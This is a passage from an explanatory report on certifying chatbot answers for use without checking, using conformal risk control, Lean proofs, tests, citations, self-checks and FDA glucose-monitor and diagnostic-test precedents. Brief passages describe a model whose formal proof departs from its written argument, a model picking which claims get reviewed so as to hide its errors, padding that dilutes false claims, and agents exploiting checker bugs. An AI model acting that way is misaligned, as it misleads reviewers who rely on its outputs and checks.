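A perfect score would remove only wrong answers, so to bring the tax chatbot's error rate from 8.3% down to a limit of 1%, it would have to leave about 7% of answers unmarked. The score in the table would have to leave between 30% and 60% unmarked, because it also removes right answers. In Kotte's tests, a model with an average error of 24% at finding names in text had to leave at least 15.6% of cases unanswered to get below 10%. At strict limits, the most successful of three statistical methods could certify a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, task, score and limit.

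Some leading models already decline many questions, but this isn't enough to justify a mark. Even for Gemini 4 Carbon, the more cautious of the two models compared earlier, 7 or 8% of the answers it gave in Artificial Analysis' test were wrong. A developer would have to set a stricter threshold for the mark.

### Choosing the threshold

A developer that picks the threshold by eye has no assurance that it will work on new questions. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, replaces that judgement with a procedure. For a chatbot that marks answers, it has five steps:

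1. Draw *n* questions at random from real use, keep them out of training, and grade the chatbot's answers. This is the calibration set.
2. Define a loss for each question. Here it is 1 if the chatbot marks the answer and the answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise.
3. Set a limit *α* on the average loss.
4. For each possible threshold, count the losses in the calibration set and add one, as if the next question were certain to go wrong. Choose the lowest threshold at which (losses + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than *α*.
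5. Fix that threshold and use it on new questions.

With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 1%, the threshold can let through up to nine marked answers that are wrong, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%. In the tax example, the threshold would be a little above 90%.

The expected loss on the next question is guaranteed to be at most *α* if that question comes from the same pool as the calibration questions, so that it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000. The guarantee holds even if the score is uncalibrated or the model is bad. With a bad model, the threshold rises until the chatbot marks very little.

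This loss measures the share of all questions that get a wrong marked answer, but users care about the share of marked answers that are wrong. If the loss is limited to 1% and the chatbot marks 60% of its answers, up to about 1.7% of the marked answers could be wrong. If it marks only 10%, up to 10% of the marked answers could be wrong.

The same five steps can't safely control the error rate of marked answers directly. The proof holds only if the loss never rises as the threshold rises, and this error rate can. Suppose a threshold marks 300 answers, three of them wrong. If a slightly higher threshold removes the mark from 100 right answers, the error rate goes up from 1% to 1.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when the loss can rise with the threshold, the procedure can exceed its limit by almost any amount.

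A later paper, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026), shows that the extra risk depends on how much the chosen threshold would move if the developer added or removed one calibration question, and it adds an allowance for that risk. In an image recognition test with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% accuracy target, the estimated allowance was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly below the target without it and slightly above with it. The allowance isn't always so small. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which an earlier published rule for choosing the threshold exceeds its limit. The paper's own method starts from a strict threshold that has passed a separate test and relaxes it only as far as the calibration data justify.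 This let the system accept more answers on three question sets, but the method could do little where the strict threshold had passed only narrowly.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over new questions and over every calibration set the developer might have drawn. With 999 questions and no wrong marked answers, the procedure can limit the average loss to 0.1%, while the rule of three gives an upper confidence bound of 0.3%, and both figures are correct. If many developers followed the procedure, their average loss would stay within the limit. But users of one chatbot depend on the single calibration set its developer drew, and if that set was lucky, the developer will choose a threshold that is too low.

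A developer can deal with this by retesting the chosen threshold on new questions, grading only the marked answers and calculating an upper confidence bound on their error rate, as it would for any domain. If the chatbot marks 40% of answers, about 750 new questions will provide 300 marked answers, enough to show an error rate below 1% if all are correct. Other methods build this assurance into the choice of threshold. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one, COIN, which uses upper confidence bounds to control the error rate of accepted answers.

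Neither approach shows how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. Because the error rate is an average, marked answers could be much less reliable for people who own shares in a foreign partnership than for employees, even though both groups would see the same mark. The guarantee also no longer holds if the mix of questions changes. When Kotte applied thresholds to new datasets on which the model's overall error exceeded the limit, the thresholds failed to keep error within the limit in 14 of 16 cases. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on held-out questions, but explicitly claims no guarantee for cases like these.

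### Proofs that a machine has checked

A machine-checked proof is the strongest evidence that can accompany a single answer, because it establishes that the answer is right, while a confidence score only predicts whether it is. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians can write such proofs in Lean, a programming language. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

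When a working kernel accepts a proof, a reader doesn't need to know who wrote it, how often its author makes mistakes or whether they meant to deceive. If a model fails in 99 attempts out of 100, the kernel rejects those 99 and accepts the correct one.

The best example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude and released on November 20, 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof itself only as Lean code, so there was no paper to referee. Nobody could read 17 million lines in a day, but the next day Lean's users certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

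Others could repeat the checks on their own machines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separately written checker called nanoda then went through the roughly 1.5 million definitions and results on which those theorems depend and found no errors. These checks let people be sure of the result before they understood why it was true. Rubinstein's own attempt to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses.

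### What a person must still confirm

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation allows *a* = *b* = *c* = 0.

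That mistake makes the theorem impossible to prove, which would alert the author. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstatement used a subtraction that gives zero whenever the true result would be negative, so 3 + 3 counted as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 up. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated version was true.

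For the Riemann hypothesis, other people had settled the wording in advance. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement 16 months earlier as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Sutherland also found that the library files used in the proof matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had changed a definition (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

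Checking a theorem's statement can be much more work. An AI system built by the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem famous for its long proof, but a reader has to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm the statement. Xena reports having met no one who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups.

People can also mistake material that accompanies an answer for proof of it. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 theorems in October 2026. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. In one case, the paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, while the code proves one of its corollaries.

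A checked formal proof doesn't show that the written explanation beside it is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. The Lean code still proves the theorem. But a model that translates its own argument into Lean can repair or replace a faulty step, so readers can't assume that the written argument is sound. A chatbot should mark the formal theorem as checked, but not the explanation.

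Finally, the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs had unrelated bugs and the proof exploited both. He concludes that independent checkers still help, because the proof needed a separate flaw in each program to pass both. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more sceptical and knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed.

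Lean's developers responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. They also wrote a version in another programming language, in case the first language's compiler has bugs. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so some circularity remains, as de Moura (2026) makes fairly clear in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. But an error would now have to get past several very different programs. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that no AI agent is known to have tried to exploit such bugs without being asked.

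A developer could therefore stop telling users to verify a theorem when experts have reviewed its statement and its proof passes several current checkers. This would cover few requests, because people rarely ask a chatbot for a theorem, and questions such as which of two flats to rent have no formal statement.

### Code tests and linked sources

Tests of computer code come fairly close to a machine-checked proof, because a machine runs them and the author's arguments can't change the result. But each test covers only the inputs it tries. If a postal tariff has 400 prices, a developer can test a postage program on all of them, which is as good as a proof for those inputs. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a thousand passed tests may all miss the one combination that breaks it.

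Tests have the same problem as formal statements, since someone must decide what the program is supposed to do. If a user asks for the cheapest postage and the model takes this to mean the cheapest tracked service, it may write a program and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong. Tests are much stronger evidence when they existed before the program or when someone else wrote them, just as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis gave readers stronger evidence than one written by Alpöge would have.

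A link to a source provides less assurance. The source has to exist, support the claim, be correct, and apply to the user's case. A program can reliably check only whether the source exists, but when Fan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 research questions and web search, its sources more often failed to support the claim than failed to exist. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that retrieval shows what sources say but does not check the model's reasoning about them. They cite a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieved documents still gave false information in 17% to 33% of queries.

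An exact quotation is a better basis for a mark than a link alone. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the named document, so users don't have to check whether the model invented them. Users still have to judge whether the quotation applies to their case, such as whether a rule from last year's tax guide applies to this year's return, so the mark should cover only the quotation.

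### Models that check their own work

When no program can check an answer, a model might be able to. It can answer several times and choose the most common answer, review its own reasoning, or pass the answer to a different model. These checks take little enough computation to run on every answer. Whether they help depends on how often the checker makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer.

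Suppose a model gets 2% of its answers wrong, and a second model that checks them misses one error in ten. If the checker's misses are unrelated to how the errors arose, 0.2% of all answers will be wrong and still pass. But suppose half of the errors come from a falsehood that both models learned, perhaps from the same web pages. The checker will miss all of those, and the rate will rise to 1.1%. Adding more checkers that learned the same falsehood cannot bring it below 1%.

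Liu and colleagues note that if training has consistently taught a model an error, every repeated sample will contain it. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol made the same mistake four times on one physics question, which would have looked like complete agreement. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which models' reasoning often got worse when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback, and other work showing that models acting as judges favour their own outputs. Much of that evidence dates from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may be better reviewers, but they can still share errors, particularly if their developers train them on similar data or on each other's outputs.

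Liu and colleagues conclude from this that self-checks can't verify correctness, because they have no outside source of truth. That is true of a self-check on its own, but a developer can supply the outside source. It can treat agreement between models as another confidence score, grade a random sample of the passing answers against a reliable reference standard, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate. The bound will include errors the models share, unless the graders share them too. A self-check can therefore help choose which answers to mark, but the evidence that the mark is reliable has to come from the graded sample.

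### Checking part of a long output

Many outputs are reports with dozens of claims, and a reviewer may have time to check only a few. In an October 2026 study, Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, worked out how much confidence such a check should give. Suppose a report contains *n* claims, *k* of them false, and a reviewer checks *b* claims chosen at random. The report passes if all of those are true. The chance *s* that this flawed report passes is

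*s* = C(*n* − *k*, *b*)/C(*n*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. If *g* was the probability before the check that the report had no false claims, the probability after a pass is

*g*/(*g* + (1 − *g*)*s*)

To test the formulas, Bańka and Chudziak built thousands of artificial reports from claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. Half of the reports were sound, and the rest each had two false claims. The reviewer checked five claims per report. As the researchers added true claims, flawed reports passed much more often.

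| Claims in the report | Flawed reports that passed | Chance that a report that passed was sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% |
| 80 | 88% | 53% |

With 80 claims, a pass barely raises the chance that a report is sound above the 50% the reviewer started with. The false claims are still there, but padding has made them harder to find. When one in five claims in a flawed report was instead false, whatever its length, the chance that a passing report was sound fell only from 82% to 76% as reports got longer. Padding is therefore most misleading for outputs that are nearly all correct, which are the ones developers will want to exempt from checking.

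To be 80% sure that a report is sound after it passes, the reviewer would have to check five claims in a report of 10, but 40 in a report of 80. To be 90% sure, the reviewer would have to check seven and 53, respectively. A small check adds even less if the developer starts out more confident. If 95% of reports are sound to begin with, a pass on five claims out of 80 raises confidence in the report to only about 95.6%.

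These results assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake and that all claims matter equally. Neither is true in practice, and a sensible reviewer wouldn't choose claims at random. In a report on a house purchase, checking the flood risk and the boundary matters more than checking the year the town was founded. A reviewer who checks the claims on which the decision depends can also avoid the problem of padding, because adding easy facts doesn't add to those claims. The developer should identify those claims before the check, since a model that chose them could leave out the ones it got wrong.

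Padding can also distort a developer's own statistics. Two false claims out of 10 is an error rate of 20%, and two out of 80 is 2.5%, but they do the same harm to a reader who relies on them. A low error rate per claim can also mean a high error rate per report. If 1% of marked claims are wrong and errors are independent, a report with 80 marked claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one error. To keep that chance below 1%, no more than about one claim in 8,000 could be wrong, and showing this would take about 24,000 correct claims in a row. Grading 300 whole reports without finding an error covers the same number of claims and doesn't require assuming that errors are independent.

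## Glucose monitors that replaced the confirming blood test

On December 20, 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Dexcom, a maker of continuous glucose monitors, to stop telling US users of its G5 monitor to confirm readings with a fingerstick blood test before dosing insulin. The device stayed the same, but its stated purpose changed from complementing blood tests to being "designed to replace fingerstick blood glucose testing for diabetes treatment decisions", according to the FDA's approval letter (2016). This is the closest precedent in medical devices for dropping verification advice, and the FDA published much of the evidence behind it.

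### What Dexcom asked for

People with type 1 diabetes, and some with type 2, take insulin to lower their blood sugar. If they take too little, high blood sugar damages their eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. If they take too much, their blood sugar can fall so low that they lose consciousness, have a seizure or die. US devices measure blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The usual target is 70 to 180, and anything below 70 counts as low blood sugar (hypoglycemia).

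A fingerstick meter measures glucose in a drop of blood at one moment. The G5 uses a thin wire under the skin to measure glucose in the fluid between cells and sends a reading to a phone or receiver every five minutes. The screen shows a graph and an arrow for the direction and speed of change. An alarm sounds at 55 mg/dL, and users can set other alerts.

Dexcom explained in its *Continuous Glucose Monitoring System Advisory Committee Briefing Materials* (2016) that some users already trusted the monitor enough to dose insulin without a fingerstick. The company couldn't teach them to do this safely, because that would have meant promoting an unapproved use. It also argued that fingersticks discouraged people from using monitors, since only about 16% of patients in a large US registry of type 1 diabetes wore one. Dexcom also had a commercial interest in the change. AJMC's *FDA Approves Dosing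 for Dexcom G5 CGM* reports that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, very rarely paid for the monitors, and that the new label could change this.

Dexcom asked to remove only the fingerstick check before each treatment decision. Users would still take two fingersticks a day to calibrate the monitor, which would let them regularly compare its readings with their blood glucose.

### How accurate the monitor was

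Dexcom relied on two existing accuracy studies, of 50 adults and 79 children. Researchers raised and lowered the participants' glucose to test the monitor across its range, and compared its readings with those of a laboratory analyser. The table gives the results from *Dexcom G5 Mobile Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (Mullally, 2016), the FDA's presentation to its panel of outside advisers. "Close" means within 20% of the true value, and "far off" means wrong by more than 40%. For readings below 80 mg/dL, the limits are 15 mg/dL and 40 mg/dL instead.

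| Monitor reading (mg/dL) | Adults: close | Children: close | Adults: far off | Children: far off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60 | 89% | 54% | 0% | 3% |
| 61–80 | 91% | 77% | 0% | 3% |
| 81–180 | 92% | 88% | 1% | 1% |
| 181–300 | 93% | 96% | 1% | 1% |
| 301–350 | 94% | 91% | 1% | 5% |
| 351–400 | 92% | 81% | 0% | 8% |

Fingerstick meters are typically close at least 95% of the time across this range, so the monitor did worse in every row except one for children. Nearly half of the children's readings between 40 and 60 were wrong by more than 15 mg/dL. This isn't visible in Dexcom's overall figure, which counted 91% of all the children's readings as close by a slightly looser standard. In a briefing document quoted in Managed Care, FDA staff called the monitor's accuracy "close to, but not as good as" that of typical meters.

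### Simulations instead of a trial

Dexcom ran no new clinical study. Mullally told the panel that a study of the new use would have had to be large and that its value was unclear. Dexcom said that severe hypoglycemia is so rare in trials that it was hard to work out how many participants a study would need, and that the company and the FDA agreed to rely on simulations.

This reason is only partly convincing. In its slides for the panel, Dexcom (2016) also reported that more than 10% of adults who use insulin have a severe episode each year. A year-long trial would need about 1,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, but about 30,000 to detect a rise to 11%. A fairly large trial could therefore have ruled out a big increase in harm, though not a small one. It would have needed more people if participants had fewer episodes than other patients, as Dexcom expected.

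One simulation followed 50,000 virtual people, none of whom could feel hypoglycemia coming on, through a single meal. It calculated one insulin dose from a meter reading and another from a monitor reading, then counted how often glucose fell below 70 mg/dL. Dosing from the monitor was riskier when glucose was rising fast before the meal, but alerts removed most of the extra risk. The simulation assumed that every timely alert prevented hypoglycemia. Dexcom identified three mistakes that made the monitor more dangerous than a meter: setting the alert too low, adjusting the dose wrongly for the arrow, and calibrating less than once a day.

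The other simulation covered two weeks and combined 100 virtual adults and 100 virtual children with 100 patterns of behaviour each. A second run covered people with a poor sense of when their glucose was low. Among adults in that group, the median time below 50 mg/dL fell from 3.9 minutes a day with a meter to 1.4 with the monitor, and episodes fell from 1.58 to 0.95 a week. For adults with a typical mix of awareness, the median time was zero with either device. Mullally pointed out that episodes below 70 became more frequent, although people spent less time below 70 overall. That reduction in time depended on optional alerts.

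### Whether people would follow the new instructions

Even with the new label, users would need a fingerstick in some situations, such as when the monitor showed no arrow or its reading didn't match their symptoms. Dexcom tested whether people would recognise these situations. Some participants said that if they woke at night with symptoms of low blood sugar but the monitor didn't confirm it, they would ignore the symptoms and go back to sleep. Others would have used a reading with no arrow.

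After an early round of testing with 47 people, Dexcom substantially rewrote its training materials. In the final round of 49 people, one of the 40 trained participants made a mistake on the monitor scenarios, compared with three of the nine untrained participants. All three were already dosing from the monitor at home. Dexcom took this as evidence that it needed permission to train people.

The results also suggest that the permission alone would not be enough. The panel decided not to make training compulsory, although new users of the phone app had to view some instructions during setup. So the group of 40 shows what training can achieve, while the nine may be closer to users who skip it. Three of the nine failed, which is a concern even though nine people are too few to give a reliable rate.

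### The panel's vote

On July 21, 2016, the panel voted 8–2 that there was reasonable assurance the monitor was safe for the new use, 9–1 that it was effective, and 8–2 that the benefits outweighed the risks. According to the FDA's *Brief Summary of the Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices Panel Meeting* (2016), most members found the accuracy studies, simulations, usability tests and experience with the device adequate taken together.

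The panel also heard from more than 35 speakers who supported the change. In *FDA Panel Votes YES to Using Dexcom’s G5 CGM for Insulin Dosing*, Runge and Brown describe patients who already dosed from the monitor and had learned how by trial and error. They credit the speakers with moving the discussion from theory to real life with diabetes. Runge and Brown were not neutral, as their organisation had campaigned for the new label.

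The FDA attached conditions when it approved the change five months later. Dexcom had to run a controlled study of adults and children who used the monitor without confirming checks. It also had to report each year how many devices it had distributed, so the FDA could judge how common reported harms were.

### Whether the reasoning was sound

The FDA had let a less accurate measurement replace a more accurate one. The main argument was that the monitor also shows how glucose is changing and can sound an alarm. Dexcom gave the example of a driver about to start a 40-minute trip with glucose falling so fast that it could reach 18 mg/dL in half an hour. Even a perfect blood test would show only the level at the start. The monitor's alarm can also wake someone who is asleep, while a meter helps only when someone decides to test.

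Many people also tested too rarely. The American Diabetes Association recommended six to ten or more tests a day for most people on intensive insulin treatment, but 34% of the patients in the registry tested three times a day or fewer. The tests could also be badly wrong. Dexcom cited an experiment by Hirose and colleagues in which people peeled a grape before testing. The median reading was 93 mg/dL when they washed their hands afterward and 360 mg/dL when they didn't. Someone who trusted the higher reading over a correct monitor reading could have taken a dangerous dose of insulin.

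These are good reasons to prefer a monitor to a meter, but most of them are not reasons to stop confirming the monitor's readings, because a person who also takes fingersticks still has the arrow and the alarms. Both simulations compared monitor users with people who had only a meter. The old instruction was to use both, so the relevant comparison was between a monitor with confirming checks and the same monitor without them.

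The argument from trends and alarms works better for people who didn't yet have a monitor. If fewer fingersticks persuaded them to get one, they would gain all its benefits over a meter. For people who already wore one but rarely confirmed its readings, the new label changed little except that Dexcom could now teach them when a check was still necessary. Careful users who did confirm readings had something to lose, because they might now stop. The panel's decision was reasonable if the first two groups were much larger than the third, but none of the studies measured this.

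The simulations were also unrealistic in some ways. Nobody in the two-week simulation exercised or was slow to respond to an alert, and its meter users all tested at least four times a day, although a third of real patients tested less often. These assumptions could bias the comparison in either direction, and it isn't obvious which device they favoured overall.

### Trials after the approval

*REPLACE-BG* (2017), published two months after the approval, made the right comparison. It was a randomised non-inferiority trial of a Dexcom monitor with and without routine confirming checks. For 26 weeks, 226 adults either confirmed readings before every treatment decision or did so only in specified situations, according to EBSCO's *In adults using subcutaneous continuous glucose monitoring for well-controlled type 1 diabetes*. Both groups spent about 64% of their time in the target range, according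 to MDedge. The only severe hypoglycemic event happened to someone who was confirming readings. Roy Beck, quoted in Healio's *CGM without confirmatory blood glucose monitoring safe, effective in type 1 diabetes* (2017), called it the first clinical trial of insulin dosing based on a monitor and said it supported the FDA's decision.

The trial is good evidence about everyday glucose control in people like its participants, but weak evidence about rare harms. Even if all 226 people had dosed without confirming and none had had a severe event, the upper confidence bound on the rate of severe events would have been about 1.3% over six months. The participants were also at unusually low risk. *Narrowing the A1c gap*, a later study that reused the data, notes that they all used insulin pumps and had no history of severe hypoglycemia or of failing to notice when their glucose was low. Even the group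 without routine checks did some checking, averaging 2.8 fingersticks a day compared with 5.4 in the other group.

Later studies included people with type 2 as well as type 1 diabetes but made less direct comparisons. Chao, Andrade and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing non‐adjunctive CGM safety at home and in new markets (ANSHIN)*, moved 77 adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes from fingersticks to a newer Dexcom monitor. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, fell by about one percentage point. But the study had no control group, 14 people didn't finish it, and most of the researchers worked for Dexcom. *Asia-Pacific Perspectives on the Role of Continuous Glucose Monitoring* cites a larger study, COACH, as evidence that dosing from a monitor may lead to fewer severe or debilitating episodes of low blood sugar.

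### The general accuracy rule

In March 2018, the FDA turned its judgement about one product into a standard for a whole type of device when it classified Dexcom's next model, the G6. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added the standard to federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1355. A maker whose monitor meets it can use a lighter approval process based on similarity to an existing device.

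The maker must compare the monitor's readings in adults with measurements from a precise laboratory method. For each row in the table, it calculates the share of readings within the tolerance, and the lower 95% confidence bound on that share must exceed the limit shown. Subtracting this bound from 100% gives an upper bound on the error rate.

| Monitor reading | Tolerance | Lower bound must exceed |
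|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL | 85% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70–180 mg/dL | 15% | 70% |
| 70–180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 15% | 80% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% |
| Whole range | 20% | 87% |

The most dangerous errors have even stricter limits. When the monitor reads below 70 mg/dL, no matching blood value in the study may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by over 1 mg/dL a minute when it is actually falling by over 2, or the reverse.

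The FDA thus tolerates many small errors and very few large ones. In the middle range, more than a quarter of readings are allowed to miss the true value by over 15%, because a moderate error there is unlikely to lead to a dangerous dose. A single limit strict enough to guard against dangerous errors would have been too strict for these readings.

For Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 2, the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reports that 88.1% of adults' readings below 70 mg/dL were within 15 mg/dL, with a lower bound of 85.9%, just above the rule's minimum. In the middle range, 75.9% of 5,340 readings were within 15%, with a lower bound of 72.9%. The bound would have been about 74.9% if those readings had been independent. The difference suggests that they were only as informative as about 550 independent readings, because each of the 144 adults supplied many of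 them.

The numerical limits don't apply to children. The maker only has to show that accuracy is similar to that in adults, or justify not having the data, and the FDA decides whether that is acceptable. For children aged 6 to 17, the lower bound for Libre 2 readings below 70 was 77.6%, which would have failed the adult standard. For ages 4 and 5, the evidence came from eight children, and the researchers compared the sensor with a fingerstick meter instead of a laboratory analyser. The FDA still cleared the monitor for people aged 4 and older.

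The rule also requires makers to study substances that could interfere with the sensor, control manufacturing quality, and run a usability study. They must publish accuracy in five glucose ranges and report how often alerts are false or missed. Some newer monitors are more accurate than the G5. Innolitics' *K213919* (2022) reports that 93.5% of readings from Dexcom's G7 were within 20% of the laboratory value.

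### The checks that remain

No monitor here has permission to tell users that they never need a fingerstick. The FDA cleared Libre 2 to replace blood tests for treatment decisions "unless otherwise indicated", and its label indicates quite a lot:

- Users must take a fingerstick if the monitor shows a "check blood glucose" symbol during the first 12 hours of a new sensor, or if a reading has no number.
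- They must also take one if the reading doesn't match how they feel.
- People who are pregnant, on dialysis or critically ill must not use the monitor, because nobody knows how well it works for them.
- Users are warned that more than 500 mg of vitamin C a day can make readings falsely high and hide a severe low.

The symbol and the missing number are the easiest of these for users to follow, because the device detects the problem itself. The advice about symptoms is weaker because it depends on people noticing a mismatch and trusting their bodies over the screen, and some of Dexcom's test participants said they would trust the screen. About 20% of patients also have a poor sense of when their glucose is low. These patients, who gain the most from alarms, are the least able to notice when an alarm fails to sound.

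Some monitors also no longer require regular comparison with blood. The G5 needed two calibration fingersticks a day, but Abbott calibrates Libre 2 sensors in the factory. A user who follows the label may therefore go for days without checking a reading against a blood test.

### Abbott's 2025 sensor correction

On November 24, 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some sensors for two newer monitors, Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus, could give readings that were too low. Someone who believes such readings over a long period may eat too much sugar or skip insulin they need. Abbott traced the fault to one of several production lines, which had made about 3 million sensors for the US. By then, it had received reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths that might be linked to the problem. Of these, 57 of the adverse events and none of the deaths occurred in the US.

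The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths reported as of January 7, 2026. In February, the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. The reports don't prove that the sensors caused every injury, and injuries that nobody connected with a sensor may be missing from the count.

A trial before approval could not have prevented this, because a trial can't reveal a fault in sensors from a production line it didn't test. Abbott estimated that about half of the 3 million US sensors had expired or been used. If people had used all of that half, the 57 US reports would be about one per 26,000 sensors. At that rate, even a trial of the faulty sensors would have needed roughly 79,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case.

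The fault also exposed a gap in the argument for relying on trends. Frequent readings help with random errors, because the next reading will probably be better, but they don't help when a sensor always reads too low, because the graph still looks consistent. A fingerstick could have revealed the error. Nobody knows how many of the injured people would have taken one under the old instructions, so the reports don't show that the FDA was wrong to change them, but they do show that the confirming check had protected against a kind of error that the monitor's other features could not catch. Abbott advised affected users to stop wearing the sensors and to use a blood glucose meter whenever readings didn't match their symptoms or expectations.

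### What carries over to a general-purpose model

An AI developer could copy the FDA's graded limits. For questions about medicine doses, it might tolerate a fair number of small rounding differences, very few doses wrong by 40%, and none wrong by a factor of ten. This works only where a nearly right answer is useful. If a postage price is 5% too low, the letter still gets returned. For most written answers, the developer would have to define the grades of error in words.

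The rule also sets its limits according to the reading that users see, not the true value. In the Libre 2 study of children aged 6 to 17, 96% of readings were within 15 mg/dL when the laboratory value was below 70, but only 83% were when the monitor read below 70. Similarly, the developer of a model that checks drug interactions should report both how often it misses a real interaction and how often it is wrong when it tells a user that two medicines are safe together. The second figure is more relevant to a user who has just received that answer.

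Dexcom's usability tests are also worth copying. If a chatbot goes back to advising users to check its answers when a question falls outside its domain, the developer has to test whether users notice. Some of Dexcom's participants didn't notice that an arrow was missing, so chatbot users may not notice when an answer lacks the mark showing it is safe to use unchecked.

Much of the rest of Dexcom's case depends on features that a general-purpose model lacks. The monitor measures one quantity between 40 and 400 mg/dL, and researchers could move volunteers' glucose through that range. Chemists can draw up a reasonable list of substances that might interfere with the sensor, but nobody can list everything that might cause errors in a general-purpose model. Dexcom's two-week simulation used a model of human physiology that researchers had built and checked with clinical data, but no comparable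 model exists for what people do with a chatbot's answers. A monitor also takes a new reading within minutes, so users often get a chance to correct a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot a legal question may act on the answer once and find out months later that it was wrong.

The argument that people already skip the check is also weaker for AI. Dexcom needed a new label before it could teach people how to dose from the monitor, but an AI developer can already tell users which answers are unreliable while still advising them to check the rest. A chatbot's speed and convenience alone don't justify dropping the advice, because people who check its answers get those benefits too. To use the argument that persuaded the panel, the developer would have to show that the advice keeps people from using the chatbot at all, and that what they do instead is worse.

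## Diagnostic tests and image readers used without an expert's reading

Diagnostic tests are more like a chatbot than glucose monitors are, because they return a single verdict such as "positive" or "negative". Regulators let people act on some of these verdicts without an expert's reading but still require a confirming check for others.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A test can miss a disease or report one that isn't there, so a single error rate describes it poorly. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Someone interpreting a result needs to know its predictive value, the share of positive (or negative) results that are right. Predictive value depends on both the test and the prevalence, the share of people taking the test who have the disease.

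OraQuick, a home HIV test that the FDA approved in 2012, has a much higher false negative rate than false positive rate. The user swabs their gums, puts the test stick in a vial and reads the result 20 to 40 minutes later. According to the FDA's *Information regarding the OraQuick In-Home HIV Test*, its sensitivity is about 92% and its specificity is 99.98%, so it misses about one infected person in 12 and wrongly flags one uninfected person in 5,000.

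Suppose a million people take the test and 0.1% of them have HIV. About 200 of the 999,000 uninfected people test positive, along with 920 of the 1,000 infected people, so nearly one positive result in five is false. The table shows how that proportion changes with prevalence.

| Users who have HIV | Positive results that are false | Negative results that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | about 1 in 12,500 |
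| 1% | 2% | about 1 in 1,240 |
| 10% | 0.2% | about 1 in 113 |

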